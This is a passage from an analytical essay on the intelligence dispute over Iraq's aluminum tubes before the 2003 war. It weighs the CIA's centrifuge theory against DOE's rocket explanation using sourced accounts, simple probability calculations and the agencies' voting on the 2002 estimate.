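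Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that centrifuges and rockets are equally likely. If the order is for rockets, there is a 95 percent chance that the tubes will match the Nasser 81. If it is for centrifuges and nobody is trying to disguise it, there is a 5 percent chance that they will match by coincidence. A disguised order always matches. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

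chance of centrifuges after a match = *c* / (*c* + *r*)

where *c* is the chance of a match if the tubes are for centrifuges and *r* the chance of a match if they are for rockets.

| How likely a centrifuge program is to disguise its order as rocket tubes | *c* | *r* | Chance of centrifuges after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never would | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| One chance in five | 24% | 95% | 20% |
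| Nineteen chances in twenty | 95% | 95% | 50% |

An analyst who takes deception seriously is right to give the match less weight. In the second row, the chance that the tubes were for centrifuges falls to 20 percent instead of 5. The match would have no effect only if he were nearly certain in advance that a centrifuge program would buy its rotors in the exact size of an existing rocket.

If an analyst is certain that Iraq would make centrifuge tubes match its rockets, a bad fit would not be evidence for either use, because he would expect tubes for centrifuges to fit as reliably as tubes for rockets. Yet the CIA's analysts took NGIC's opinion that the tubes made poor rocket bodies as support for the centrifuge theory, while explaining away the tubes' actual fit as deception. The commissioners said that in some quarters the theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved".

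The disguise seems unlikely. Sanctions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for either purpose, so calling them rocket parts would not have got them through. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led Iraq's nuclear weapons program before 1991, told the Iraq Survey Group after the war that a rocket cover story would have been of little use when Iraq had trouble importing anything. The Jordanian buyer's story about car parts also suggests that buying rocket parts was something to hide.

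### What the inspectors found

A better test of whether the rockets were a cover story was to check on site whether Iraq was making them, which inspectors could do from late 2002. They collected design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, some of them during unannounced visits, and interviewed people from both the rocket program and the old centrifuge program.

Albright's account of what they found also explains why a country with tens of thousands of rocket tubes would order more. Most of the old stock was ruined. An Iraqi company had found a way to save the better tubes by machining and then anodizing them, and it threw away any that showed white pits through the clear coating. Iraq salvaged fewer than 20,000 of the original 160,000. By 2001 it was making about 50 rockets a day. It finished some 13,000, painted most of them green and shipped them to military depots. At the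 end of 2002 it had about 7,000 good tubes left, less than a year's supply.

Even so, the new orders were large. At 10,000 rockets a year, 60,000 tubes would have lasted six years, and the 114,000 that Iraq eventually sought would have lasted more than eleven.

ElBaradei's conclusions grew firmer as inspections continued. In the IAEA statement of 27 January 2003, after 60 days of inspections, he told the Security Council that the tubes' specifications appeared consistent with copying rockets and that the tubes were not directly suitable for centrifuges. By 7 March, according to the United Nations summary, he saw no indication that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. His inspectors had also looked for a program that might be using rocket tubes for both rockets and centrifuges. Albright thinks that before inspections resumed, one could legitimately have argued that such a program existed.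 But the inspectors found no sign that Iraq had diverted any of the 160,000 older tubes to centrifuges.

Iraq gave the inspectors at least one false answer. In a letter of 6 March 2003, it claimed that rockets made from the old tubes had met the new, tighter specification. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that this claim was incorrect, and a captured quality-control document contradicted it. The false answer concerned the precision of the old tubes and did not affect the match in metal and size.

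### The evidence that fitted rockets badly

The invasion let the Iraq Survey Group examine captured papers and question Iraqis who no longer answered to Saddam. It interviewed the heads of the former centrifuge and weapons programs and many of the people behind the rocket. None of them admitted to any purpose for the tubes except rockets. Some had reasons to protect themselves, and the interviewees contradicted one another on many details, but the group found no program to design a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminum rotor.

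The group also investigated the signs that had pointed to a nuclear purpose. Iraq's atomic energy commission had handled one of the tubes in early 2001, to test the metal's composition at the request of one of the companies making the rockets. A senior official, Huwaysh, had also taken an interest in the tubes, and he said that the defense ministry wanted rockets for launchers the army already had. The group could not confirm that Saddam himself had asked for them.

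Some of its findings fitted the rocket explanation badly. In mid-2002, frustrated by its failure to import tubes, Iraq began trying to make its own. The press at its aluminum plant was too weak for the alloy, but another method yielded about 50 tubes a day. These were less precise than the tubes Iraq was seeking abroad, and workers stacked them or shipped them in ordinary wooden boxes, without the packing its import orders required. In late 2002 the lead production engineer told Huwaysh that using the less precise tubes would not affect the rocket's performance. The tubes passed flight tests, and the army approved the looser specification in January 2003. Yet when the war began, Iraq was still negotiating with a Syrian company for tubes made to the tighter specification.

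If the rockets flew well enough with rougher tubes, Iraq did not need the precise ones. Many of the engineers did not want the rocket, and the committee's chairman said he and others preferred Iraq's 107 mm model, which was easier to make and carried a bigger warhead.

The group's explanation was largely bureaucratic. Once the committee had set the specification, nobody was allowed to loosen it. Huwaysh insisted on approving any change to the design, and the staff feared his anger if a change made rockets fail. With a war approaching, Iraq could make only a limited number of tubes at home, at high cost, so it had reason to keep looking abroad. The army's approval also probably came too late for anyone to send new drawings to the Syrian firm.

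Outside evidence supported the explanation that fear and muddle produced the odd specifications. Several witnesses described the same fear, the weight rule accounts for the new diameters, and Iraq was visibly making and testing rockets from such tubes. This support matters because fear and muddle could explain almost any odd specification, much as the cover story could explain away almost any evidence of rockets. The facts that are awkward for the rocket explanation also support the centrifuge theory less than they first seem to. They show that Iraq asked for more precision than its rockets needed, but the theory still lacks a centrifuge for the tubes to go into.

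One last report, from a foreign government in mid-2004, seemed more promising. A potential supplier had reportedly been asked for tubes 84 mm across, too wide for the rocket launcher. The group could not establish that the request came from Iraq, but it found a document showing that Iraq already owned 500 tons of 7075 aluminum in shafts 120 mm thick. Iraq had been using this metal to make rocket tubes, and could have made tubes wider than 84 mm from it.

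By March 2005, according to the *Case Study*, the CIA's analysts agreed that the tubes had most likely been for rockets. The agency had still not published a reassessment.

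## Would Iraq have built centrifuges from these tubes?

In the *Case Study*, the WMD Commission called the CIA's judgments on whether the tubes suited centrifuges "more defensible" than its judgments on rockets, but thought DOE had come closer to the truth.

On 10 April 2001 the CIA told senior officials that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The next day, DOE's specialists replied that the tubes were too narrow, too heavy and too long to be of much practical use in a centrifuge, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004).

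Centrifuge experts from both agencies told the Commission that the answer depended mainly on two measurements. The tube had to be wide enough inside for the gas to flow properly, and its wall could not be too thick. DOE thought the tubes met neither requirement, but the CIA thought they were good enough, mostly because they resembled two old centrifuge designs.

### The two old designs

The German scientist Gernot Zippe developed one of these designs in the 1950s, and an American, Jesse Beams, developed the other in the 1940s. Descriptions of both were publicly available, so Iraqi engineers could have read them.

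Accounts differ on whether the CIA first claimed in June or July 2001 that the tubes matched a centrifuge design. June is better supported, because the Brookings article quotes a CIA claim, in a document dated 14 June, that the tubes' dimensions "match those of a publicly available gas centrifuge design from the 1950s". The CIA meant Zippe's design, but the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the tubes matched none of his designs.

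By October 2002 the claim was more modest. Most agencies said in the NIE that the tubes "nearly matched" the size of Zippe's and were "similar" to those in the Beams machine Iraq had worked on before the Gulf War. The diameter was close to Zippe's, but the length and wall thickness were not, so the drafters compared those with the Beams machine instead. The Brookings article compares this to finding a creature with a child's weight and an adult's height, and concluding it must be human.

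Drawing on more than one design makes a match much easier to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tube unconnected with centrifuges has one chance in five of coming close to a given design on any one dimension, and that these chances are independent. An analyst compares three dimensions and accepts a match to any of *n* designs for each. The chance that all three will match something is

(1 − 0.8ⁿ)³

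| Designs the analyst may draw on | Chance that all three dimensions match something |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 30% |

Matching all three dimensions of a single centrifuge design would be impressive, but nearly a third of unrelated tubes would pass if each dimension could match any of five designs. A tube with one centrifuge's diameter and another's wall thickness would also make a different centrifuge from either, and nobody has shown that such a machine works.

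The CIA's analysts had more than two designs to choose from, because Zippe had built several machines of different sizes. In January 2003 Joe, the CIA's leading advocate of the centrifuge theory, gave a briefing in Vienna with a table that listed "The Zippe" centrifuge. According to Albright, a participant asked which one he meant, and Joe repeated, the Zippe centrifuge. When the participant pointed out that there were several, Joe admitted that he knew this and had picked the one that fitted his conclusion.

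The comparison with the Beams centrifuge was stronger, because Iraq had tried that design. WINPAC's analysts said Iraq had pursued a version with aluminum walls more than 3.0 mm thick, close to the 3.3 mm of the disputed tubes. This fit their broader argument that Iraq would build whatever centrifuge it could.

But Albright reports that Iraq ran two experimental Beams centrifuges and abandoned the design in 1989 without putting uranium gas into either, so neither enriched any uranium. DOE pointed out that Beams himself had never got his design beyond a pilot plant, and called the resemblance irrelevant and misleading.

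DOE expected Iraq to return to the better European design it had pursued with covert help from German engineers. WINPAC replied, fairly, that those machines needed rotors of carbon fiber or a special steel that Iraq could not make.

After the invasion Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge program before 1991, told Albright that he would never have chosen aluminum rotors, because he would have needed too many machines. If ordered to restart, he had planned to use proven designs. He wanted American help to leave Iraq, which gave him a reason to be agreeable, but he also handed over about 200 drawings and several centrifuge parts he had hidden from inspectors. Iraq had therefore kept the knowledge needed to build the better machines. This makes a return to the abandoned aluminum design less likely, though it does not fully answer WINPAC, because Iraq would still have needed carbon fiber.

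### How thick were Zippe's walls?

The sharpest dispute over the Zippe comparison concerned a single number.

| | Wall thickness |
|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought | 3.3 mm |
| Zippe's design, according to DIA in August 2001 | 2.8 mm |
| Zippe's design, as the CIA read the published description | 1.0–2.8 mm |
| Zippe's rotors, as DOE learned from Zippe | no more than 1.1 mm |

DOE's specialists got their figure by asking Zippe, which Joe had not done. On that figure the Iraqi tubes were three times too thick.

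The CIA replied that the published description of Zippe's machine does not state a wall thickness. A reader has to work it out from the other specifications, and the CIA's analysts thought anything from 1.0 to 2.8 mm was possible.

This reply is better than it may seem, because Iraqi engineers could not ask Zippe himself, so what mattered was what they could have learned from his report. A DOE analyst conceded to the Commission that the report was probably Iraq's only source on the design, and that it does not give the rotor's wall thickness. The officer who oversaw nuclear questions for the NIE said DOE had admitted that Zippe built at least one rotor with a thicker wall. DOE denied having admitted this.

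The published text left room for uncertainty about the thickness of Zippe's walls, but a range of 1.0 to 2.8 mm does not justify DIA's statement that they were 2.8 mm thick. DIA chose the top of the range, which was closest to the Iraqi tubes, and the Iraqi walls were still about 18 percent thicker than that.

### The meeting in Vienna

In July 2001 Joe flew to Vienna with a DOE expert to explain the theory to the IAEA. Joe had worked with American centrifuges about 40 feet tall, which were very different from the aluminum ones that some of the IAEA's experts had built and run.

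According to Albright, Joe argued that if Iraq cut the tubes and thinned their walls, it would have something like the rotor of an old Zippe machine, with a similar mass. DOE's experts had already told him he had forgotten to count the end caps and another part. With those included, his rotor was too heavy, so he assumed a much thinner wall to bring the mass back down.

This restored the match, but only if Iraq cut away most of each tube's wall. Barstow and colleagues report that British experts found it "paradoxical" for Iraq to order such finely made tubes only to rebuild each one. DOE's specialists thought Iraq could do the work if it had the right tools, but the changes they had in mind went as far as melting the tubes down and starting again. Critics began to suspect that the CIA was designing a centrifuge to fit the tubes.

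The IAEA's experts spent hours going through the errors they saw. One told Albright that Joe always gave the "same answer, no matter what the objections were".

Albright wrote his account of the meeting after the invasion and based it on what Joe's opponents, most of them unnamed, told him. But one expert had complained to Albright that the analysis was "really bad" in the summer of 2001, long before the outcome of the dispute was known. Two senior IAEA officials later said they had learned secondhand that Joe went home and falsely reported that the agency supported him. However, Washington did not have to rely on Joe for the IAEA's opinion, because the agency also used the embassy in Vienna to send reports challenging the theory.

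### Too many tubes, too few parts

Specialists at Oak Ridge calculated that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq's best prototype from before the Gulf War could do four to five times as much enrichment.

A plant needs more centrifuges if each one is less capable. Oak Ridge estimated that one weapon a year would require 10,000 to 14,000 machines. The NIE's figure of 25,000 for two weapons a year comes to 12,500 for each, so the CIA and DOE hardly differed on how many machines Iraq would need.

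Agencies on both sides also thought the size of Iraq's order supported their view. The CIA took it as a sign that Iraq was about to build an enormous centrifuge plant. DOE, INR and the IAEA replied that the order was far larger than a centrifuge program would need and looked more like an order for rockets.

The NIE's drafters assumed that Iraq would cut each tube to make two rotors, which gives the following totals:

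| | Machines | Tubes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One weapon a year, by Oak Ridge's estimate | 10,000–14,000 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Two weapons a year, by the NIE's estimate | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Every tube in the first order used | 120,000 | 60,000 |

The first order alone was therefore about nine to twelve times what Iraq needed for one weapon a year. According to the Commission, the tubes Iraq was seeking could have made 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, enough for eight to ten weapons a year. DOE pointed out that no country seeking its first weapons had ever run that many.

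If Iraq had lost three quarters of the rotors from its first order, it would still have had 30,000, more than it needed for two weapons a year. This makes it harder to defend the CIA by saying that a smuggler orders extra because customs officers may seize some of the goods and many rotors will break. Iraq did have reason to expect breakages. Barstow and colleagues report that it had never made more than a dozen prototypes, and that half of them failed when their rotors broke.

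The CIA's argument from the size of the order also assumed what it was meant to prove. If the tubes were for rotors, 60,000 of them meant a huge plant and a frightening program. That made it important to find out what the tubes were for, but it wasn't evidence that they were for rotors. For that, an analyst had to ask which kind of buyer would want 60,000 tubes. An army that fires rockets by the thousand plausibly would. Iraq's centrifuge program had, according to Obeidi, got only one of its prototypes to enrich uranium, so it would have had little use for the 120,000 rotors the tubes would have made.

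It would also have needed a great many other parts. Albright lists some of those required for the NIE's 25,000 machines:

- 25,000 upper bearings
- 25,000 lower bearings
- 25,000 outer casings
- 50,000 end caps

Iraq would have needed 125,000 other parts to go with 12,500 tubes. In April 2001, the day after the CIA's first report, DOE's specialists asked why Iraq wasn't shopping for the rest of the equipment. The CIA could answer then that it was early and that Iraq might buy the rotors first. When the NIE came out nearly eighteen months later, Iraq was still looking for tubes, and nobody had seen it buy the other parts in numbers close to these.

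Iraq would also have had to hide the project for years. DIA estimated in November 2001 that Iraq could use the tubes to build a working set of linked centrifuges in five to seven years. Albright argues that Iraq would have had to expect discovery before the plant produced much, so the tubes were an odd choice for a government that needed speed and secrecy.

One DOE analyst told Senate investigators that if Iraq really wanted to use the tubes for centrifuges, "we should just give them the tubes". He was exaggerating, but spending years on a bad design would have left Iraq with less time and money for a good one.

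### The spin tests

Some experts doubted that the tubes would work in centrifuges at all. Those DOE consulted included Houston Wood, a University of Virginia professor who had helped design the American centrifuge. According to *Engineering nuclear nonproliferation* (Feigenoff 2014), a profile of Wood that the university supplied, DOE asked him whether the tubes could be used for centrifuges and he said no. In Albright's account, Wood concluded only that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges, which is closer to DOE's official position.

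A single successful test could refute the claim that the tubes would not work in centrifuges, but it could do little to weaken the claim that Iraq was unlikely to use them that way.

A centrifuge rotor has to survive very high speeds, so the CIA's WINPAC had a contractor spin the tubes to see whether they were strong enough. In the first test, the contractor reportedly spun one successfully at 60,000 revolutions per minute. The NIE included the result but called it only a rough indication. It noted that the contractor had not first balanced the tube, a step that is essential for running at full speed, and that faster tests would follow.

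Those tests took place in January 2003, and the contractors' first findings suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not distinguished tube failures from test equipment failures. The contractors then supplied a "correction" with new data, and the CIA concluded that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. After the invasion, the CIA reissued its report with corrections in May 2003 and again in June. DOE reviewed the tests in May and argued that the results did not support the CIA's conclusion.

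The gap between 60,000 and 90,000 is larger than it looks. The stress in a spinning tube grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the speed makes the stress four times as great. Compared with the stress at 90,000 revolutions per minute, the stress in the first test was

(60,000 / 90,000)² = 4/9, or about 44 percent

The first test imposed less than half the stress that the tubes would undergo at the higher speed, though an official who saw the two speeds might have thought the test had gone two thirds of the way.

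The CIA may have been right about the January failures. If the equipment broke first, the test gave no information about the tube. But the agency had cited the first test, which used an unbalanced tube, as support for the centrifuge theory, and it attacked the method when the tubes seemed to fail. A former head of INR told the Commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". The two agencies could have avoided much of the quarrel by agreeing beforehand how to run the tests and what would count as a failure.

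DOE had no part in the tests. When the Senate committee asked Joe why, he said the CIA had paid for them and was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The committee singled out this answer for criticism. Joe's superiors said he had been quoted out of context and called him an open-minded analyst who went out of his way to test his theories.

Even if they were right about Joe, paying for a test is a poor reason to keep the government's main centrifuge experts away from it. DOE's specialists were going to examine the results anyway and could have raised their objections before the contractors started. DOE can also be criticized for never testing the tubes itself.

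The CIA did seek one outside opinion, from a panel of centrifuge experts it convened in September 2002. A passage reproduced by National Review describes them as highly experienced people from Oak Ridge. The panel heard from both the CIA and DOE, looked at sample tubes, and concluded that the tubes were consistent with centrifuge rotors and inconsistent with rocket motors. An official who heard of this would reasonably have taken it seriously as expert support for the CIA. But the panel was wrong about the rockets, and it later told the Senate committee that it had worked mainly from "a stack of documents provided by the CIA".

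### What an outsider could have followed

An official without engineering training could not have judged how badly a narrow rotor would perform, or whether the CIA had correctly calculated the range of wall thicknesses from Zippe's report. He also could not have told whether a tube or the test equipment had failed in January. Secrecy made it harder for him to get help, because DOE's figure for the thickest wall that suited Zippe's best design was classified and he could not have shown it to an engineer outside the government.

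However, he could have followed the dispute over whether the tubes matched a Zippe centrifuge. He only needed to ask which Zippe centrifuge the CIA meant, whether all the dimensions came from the same machine, and whether anyone had consulted Zippe. He could also have divided the number of tubes by the number a bomb program needed, and asked who was selling Iraq the bearings.

Someone would have had to tell him that stress grows with the square of speed. He could then have worked out the 44 percent himself without having to choose between the CIA and DOE, because the rule is ordinary physics.

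Another clue was easy to understand. In its September 2002 note, the Department of Energy mentioned reports that the Iraqis had tested the tubes under pressure, which is the usual way to test a rocket motor case. Someone who wanted a centrifuge rotor would normally test it by spinning it, but the people who ran spin tests on these tubes were working for the CIA.

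## How agencies without centrifuge experts chose a side

The intelligence agencies took their formal positions on the tubes in late September 2002, when they met to agree the text of the NIE. The CIA and DIA said the tubes were for centrifuges. According to the *Case Study*, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) agreed with them, while DOE and INR dissented. Albright says that roughly ten agencies had one vote each, and that several military intelligence services also backed the CIA.

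| Agency | What it could check for itself | Whose judgment it relied on | What it thought the tubes were for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Centrifuge calculations, through a few analysts | Its leading centrifuge analyst, and NGIC on rockets | Centrifuges |
| DIA | Iraq's earlier centrifuge designs | Its own analysts | Centrifuges |
| NSA | Intercepted communications | Unknown | Centrifuges |
| NGA | Satellite images | Unknown | Centrifuges |
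| DOE | Rotor performance and the size of Iraq's rockets | Its laboratories | Rockets |
| INR | The size of the order and the buyers' conduct | DOE, on the engineering | Rockets |

The Commission did not explain why NSA and NGA voted as they did. Satellite images had shown some construction at a suspect site in about 2000, but they did not reveal its purpose. Intercepted communications were of little use overall, but the commissioners said the intercepts had played a key role in some respects too secret to discuss. NSA may therefore have had a reason that is still classified.

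Both agencies could have looked up the match between the tubes and Iraq's rocket. Barstow and colleagues report that DOE published it on 9 May 2001, nearly 17 months before the NIE came out, in a secret newsletter on a website for the intelligence agencies and the White House.

DIA's analysts called other uses possible but less likely because the tubes' specifications were "consistent with late 1980s Iraqi gas centrifuge rotor designs". But a resemblance to a centrifuge part does not make rockets less likely if the tubes resemble a rocket part even more closely.

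Most people at the CIA also had to rely on someone else's judgment of the engineering. Its weapons centre, WINPAC, had hundreds of employees, but only a dozen or so had a technical background in nuclear arms and fuel production, and only the leading advocate of the centrifuge theory had operated centrifuges. He was fairly junior, and the CIA says other people wrote most of its reports on the tubes. But the agency produced at least 15 of these reports between April 2001 and September 2002, and Barstow and colleagues found that they kept restating his main conclusions. According to Albright, the CIA officers who took part in the seizure in Jordan had no centrifuge skills and apparently depended on the same man's analysis.

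Four of the agencies in the table chose centrifuges, but at most two of them had studied whether the tubes would work as rotors. An agency's agreement is evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges only if the agency would have been less likely to agree had the tubes been for rockets. As far as the public record shows, NSA and NGA had no independent way to tell which use was intended.

### The "national experts" on rockets

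CIA analysts reasonably trusted the Army's rocket specialists at NGIC, whose opinion made them more confident in their own view. But NGIC had formed that opinion without knowing the dimensions of Iraq's 81 mm rocket.

The CIA then repeated NGIC's opinion in a paper titled *Iraq's Hunt for Aluminum Tubes*. The paper said that "some" in the intelligence community thought the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons. It added that NGIC, the "national experts on conventional military systems", had found such uses "highly unlikely". Barstow and colleagues describe what appears to be the same paper, sent to policymakers in late September 2002, as the first CIA report to acknowledge the rocket theory's supporters.

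The CIA gave its readers NGIC's credentials and left out DOE's. A reader who knew nothing about rockets or centrifuges would naturally have preferred the view of the national experts to that of people described only as "some". The choice would have been harder if the CIA had written that the dissenters at DOE were the government's main centrifuge specialists.

Readers could also count NGIC's opinion twice. Suppose the CIA's own centrifuge work justifies odds of two to one that the tubes are for centrifuges, and a competent rocket specialist's opinion should multiply those odds by four. The CIA's analysts hear the specialist and report odds of eight to one. A reader who accepts that figure and then hears the specialist's opinion may mistake it for new evidence and multiply by four again.

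| How the reader treats the rocket specialist's opinion | Odds for centrifuges | Chance of centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Counts it once | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Counts it twice | 32 to 1 | 97% |

These figures are only illustrative. But NGIC's opinion deserved very little weight, so the top row is closest to what a well-informed reader should have believed. The double counting would have been an error even if NGIC had been right.

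NGIC may not have been fully independent of the CIA. One expert told Albright he did not believe the CIA's analysts had given NGIC complete information. That is an unnamed critic's opinion, and NGIC's analysts instead attributed their mistake to never having received DOE's reports.

Albright, citing press reports, gives another example, a senior Pentagon official who was an expert on nuclear weapons. In 2002 someone told him that the tubes had perfect dimensions for centrifuges and fitted no known Iraqi rocket, and he concluded that the rocket explanation was bogus. His conclusion followed from what he had heard, but the statement about rockets was false, and his knowledge of nuclear weapons did not help him notice.

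The agencies that worked on the NIE could have made the same mistake. The estimate included a chart meant to show how closely the tubes matched a Zippe centrifuge, but the chart omitted the dimensions of Iraq's 81 mm rocket. The CIA's leading centrifuge analyst also left out the rocket when he briefed the IAEA in January 2003. A DOE expert called part of that briefing intellectually dishonest because the analyst was known to have the rocket's figures.

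### DOE's two answers

DOE's position was awkward for the NIE's drafters because the government's leading centrifuge experts rejected the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. According to Barstow and colleagues, DOE's representatives solved the problem by telling the other agencies that they still did not believe the tubes were for centrifuges but could agree that Iraq was restarting its program.

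DOE had moved toward this view in stages. In August 2001 its analysts wrote that some Iraqi activities "could be preliminary steps" toward reviving a centrifuge program. In July 2002 they titled a report *Nuclear Reconstitution Efforts Underway?*, and by late September they judged that such efforts were underway. DOE's representative justified the firmer view largely by citing reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger.

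DOE's representative had been acting head of its intelligence office for five months, and one senior nuclear official called him "not savvy on technical issues". Several senior scientists in the department saw no compelling evidence of a revived program, and his position astonished them. Anyone who deferred to DOE because of its laboratories therefore got the laboratories' view of the tubes, but only the intelligence office's view of the program.

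The Commission also doubted that DOE's agreement rested on evidence alone. The officer who oversaw nuclear questions for the NIE had asked DOE to explain its reasoning at the meeting, and later said he had not fully understood it. Another former senior intelligence officer thought the position "made sense politically but not substantively". DOE's analyst denied that anyone had applied political pressure, but conceded that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting."

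### What a reader of the estimate would have made of it

The CIA and DOE reached the same conclusion from different evidence, but each doubted evidence the other relied on. Their agreement therefore gave readers much less reason to trust the conclusion than such agreement normally would.

| | Were the tubes good evidence of a nuclear program? | Were the reports about African uranium? | Was Iraq restarting its program? |
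|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | Not very | Yes |
| DOE | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | Not shown |

Two of these three agencies accepted the conclusion, even though two rejected the tubes as evidence and two gave the uranium reports little or no weight. The CIA and DOE also relied on some of the same evidence, including the magnets and the balancing machines, but the Commission found it too weak to support the conclusion by itself.

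According to Barstow and colleagues, the drafters used the shared conclusion to avoid the argument about the tubes and put the written dissents in a ten-page annex. The declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) show how the dispute looked to someone who read only the opening pages. "Most agencies" believed that several Iraqi purchases, including attempts to obtain "high-strength aluminum tubes for centrifuge rotors", were "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment program. The dispute was about what the tubes were for, yet the drafters wrote the CIA's answer into their description of the evidence.

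DOE's view followed in parentheses, beginning with a statement that DOE agreed Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. According to a statement two items later, "all agencies" agreed on how much uranium 25,000 centrifuges made from such tubes could enrich. A hurried reader would probably have thought that DOE accepted the main point and had a reservation about one piece of evidence.

The CIA's defenders could fairly reply that the estimate disclosed the disagreement. Kerr reported in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) that John McLaughlin, then acting head of the CIA, admitted that the key judgments needed more qualification but said that anyone who read the whole estimate would find "ample material for serious debate". In the dissent printed at the end of the key judgments, INR wrote that it accepted the view of DOE's "technical experts" that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges.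 A careful reader with no engineering knowledge could have asked why the agency with those experts disagreed with "most agencies".

The agencies' confidence levels were of little help to a reader without centrifuge expertise. The Commission says the agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. But Barstow and colleagues say the agencies had high confidence that Iraq was rebuilding the program, and moderate confidence about how soon it could have a bomb.

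The newspaper's version seems more likely. The declassified list puts the judgment that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs one confidence level above the judgment that it had no nuclear weapon yet but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009. Stuart Cohen of the National Intelligence Council said the confidence level for the judgment that Iraq had no nuclear weapon was moderate, so the level for the judgment about continuing programs would have been high.

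That rating covered Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs in a single line. The agencies did not rate the tubes separately, even though they disagreed about them most. Other cautions may have disappeared during drafting. According to a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, quoted in Business Insider, the CIA's assessment lost several qualifiers as the draft went up the chain of command.

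### Discounting the people who knew centrifuges

The CIA reportedly discounted DOE's view because it thought the department had underestimated Iraq before 1991, though the CIA had done the same. DOE also did not seem inclined to play down the Iraqi threat in 2002, when it was the only agency to give much weight to the uranium reports. Its rejection of the tubes as evidence should have been more credible because it was ready to believe that Iraq was seeking a bomb.

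Much of what is known about how the CIA treated DOE comes from DOE's side. Albright was a party to the public dispute, and Barstow and colleagues report that members of DOE's team quietly helped his institute with the reports it began to publish in September 2002. His unnamed sources may overlap with theirs, so agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it seems. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had access to the CIA's reports and could question both sides, found that the agency's analysts had in several cases improperly kept useful expertise out of the debate. This finding supports the general picture, though not every detail of Albright's account.

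Albright's most serious allegation, which he reports secondhand, is that the CIA's analyst misrepresented the IAEA's view in Washington after the July 2001 meeting in Vienna. The IAEA did accept that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and an analyst who thought that was the main question might have reported it as support. The analyst may also have lied, and Albright's evidence is too weak to show which happened.

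Washington had the IAEA's real opinion from other channels, but some analysts found reasons to ignore it. Albright reports that when they heard the IAEA disagreed with the CIA, some said of the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, "Well, he's Egyptian." His nationality had no bearing on the tubes, and the technical judgment was not his alone, since the team of centrifuge specialists that the IAEA later assembled came from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. According to the Senate committee, after inspections resumed the CIA also tried to undermine the IAEA's work in secret assessments that it sent only to senior policymakers.

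### The panel that met once

The agencies already had a standing committee of nuclear specialists, JAEIC, for disputes like this one. It had assessed Iraq's nuclear program several times, most recently in 1999. If it had examined the tubes, NSA and NGA would have had a better basis for their judgment than the CIA's word or DOE's.

Albright's source, an unnamed official, said JAEIC did not evaluate them. Barstow and colleagues, who interviewed officials on both sides, found that JAEIC held one formal session on the dispute in early August 2002, with more than a dozen experts from the two camps. The organizers postponed a second meeting planned for later that month, and a third, planned for early September, never took place. One of the officials involved said that events had overtaken them.

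The two accounts agree if Albright's source meant that the panel never reached a judgment. If he meant that it never considered the question, he was probably wrong, because the newspaper's account is more detailed and draws on people from both camps.

Each side blamed the other for the delay. Some DOE officials said the CIA had opposed using the panel, while CIA officials insisted that their agency was the first to request it, in July 2002. The panel's chairman that year came from DOE, which makes it harder to hold the CIA wholly responsible. Even by the CIA's account, no agency asked for the panel's help until about 15 months after the first CIA report on the tubes.

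On 26 August Vice President Cheney said in a speech that Iraq had resumed its efforts to get nuclear weapons. In September Democratic senators pressed for a new National Intelligence Estimate, and the agencies had to write it in days so that Congress would have it before voting on war.

The panel might have deadlocked, since its members would have had the same disagreement. But it could have compared NGIC's opinion about rockets with DOE's measurements of an Iraqi rocket, and its engineers would have seen that the measurements matched the tubes.

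### London and Canberra

British and Australian intelligence officials were more cautious about the tubes than most American agencies. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, thought Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges, but neither the committee nor the government's public dossier claimed definitive intelligence that this was their purpose. British experts thought the tubes would need "substantial re-engineering" to work in centrifuges.

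The British stayed cautious despite some pressure from Prime Minister Tony Blair's office. Alastair Campbell, his communications director, tried and failed to get the tubes into the executive summary of the government's public dossier. Albright cites a parliamentary inquiry that described this as Campbell's only attempt to interfere substantively with the draft. The British were less careful about other evidence. In the same dossier, they said they had intelligence that Iraq had sought large amounts of uranium from Africa.

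Australia had more reason to favor the centrifuge theory because its intelligence services had helped uncover the first shipment and took pride in the seizure. According to an Australian television report that Albright cites, CIA officials flew to Australia in late 2001 to strengthen support, and people there found their case compelling. Australian government nuclear scientists later obtained samples of the seized tubes and grew skeptical.

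The Commission quotes a description of the Australian assessments as "inconsistent and changeable". This may partly reflect people changing their minds as they heard new arguments. In July 2002 Australia's services wrote that American agencies disagreed about the tubes and that the evidence was "patchy and inconclusive".

The British and the Australians distinguished between what Iraq could do with the tubes and what it intended to do with them, and said they did not know its intentions. NSA and NGA could have done the same. INR, which also had no centrifuge specialists, told readers whose engineering judgment it was using and where it thought the evidence fell short.

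More than two months before the NIE, the Australians warned that the American agencies were divided. George Tenet, who ran the CIA and was the President's main intelligence adviser, told the Senate committee that he learned only in September how deep the disagreement was.

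## What officials and members of Congress were shown

The CIA supplied much of what President Bush and his senior advisers read about the tubes. Its analysts wrote and presented the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles, often based on the latest reports, that Bush received each morning.

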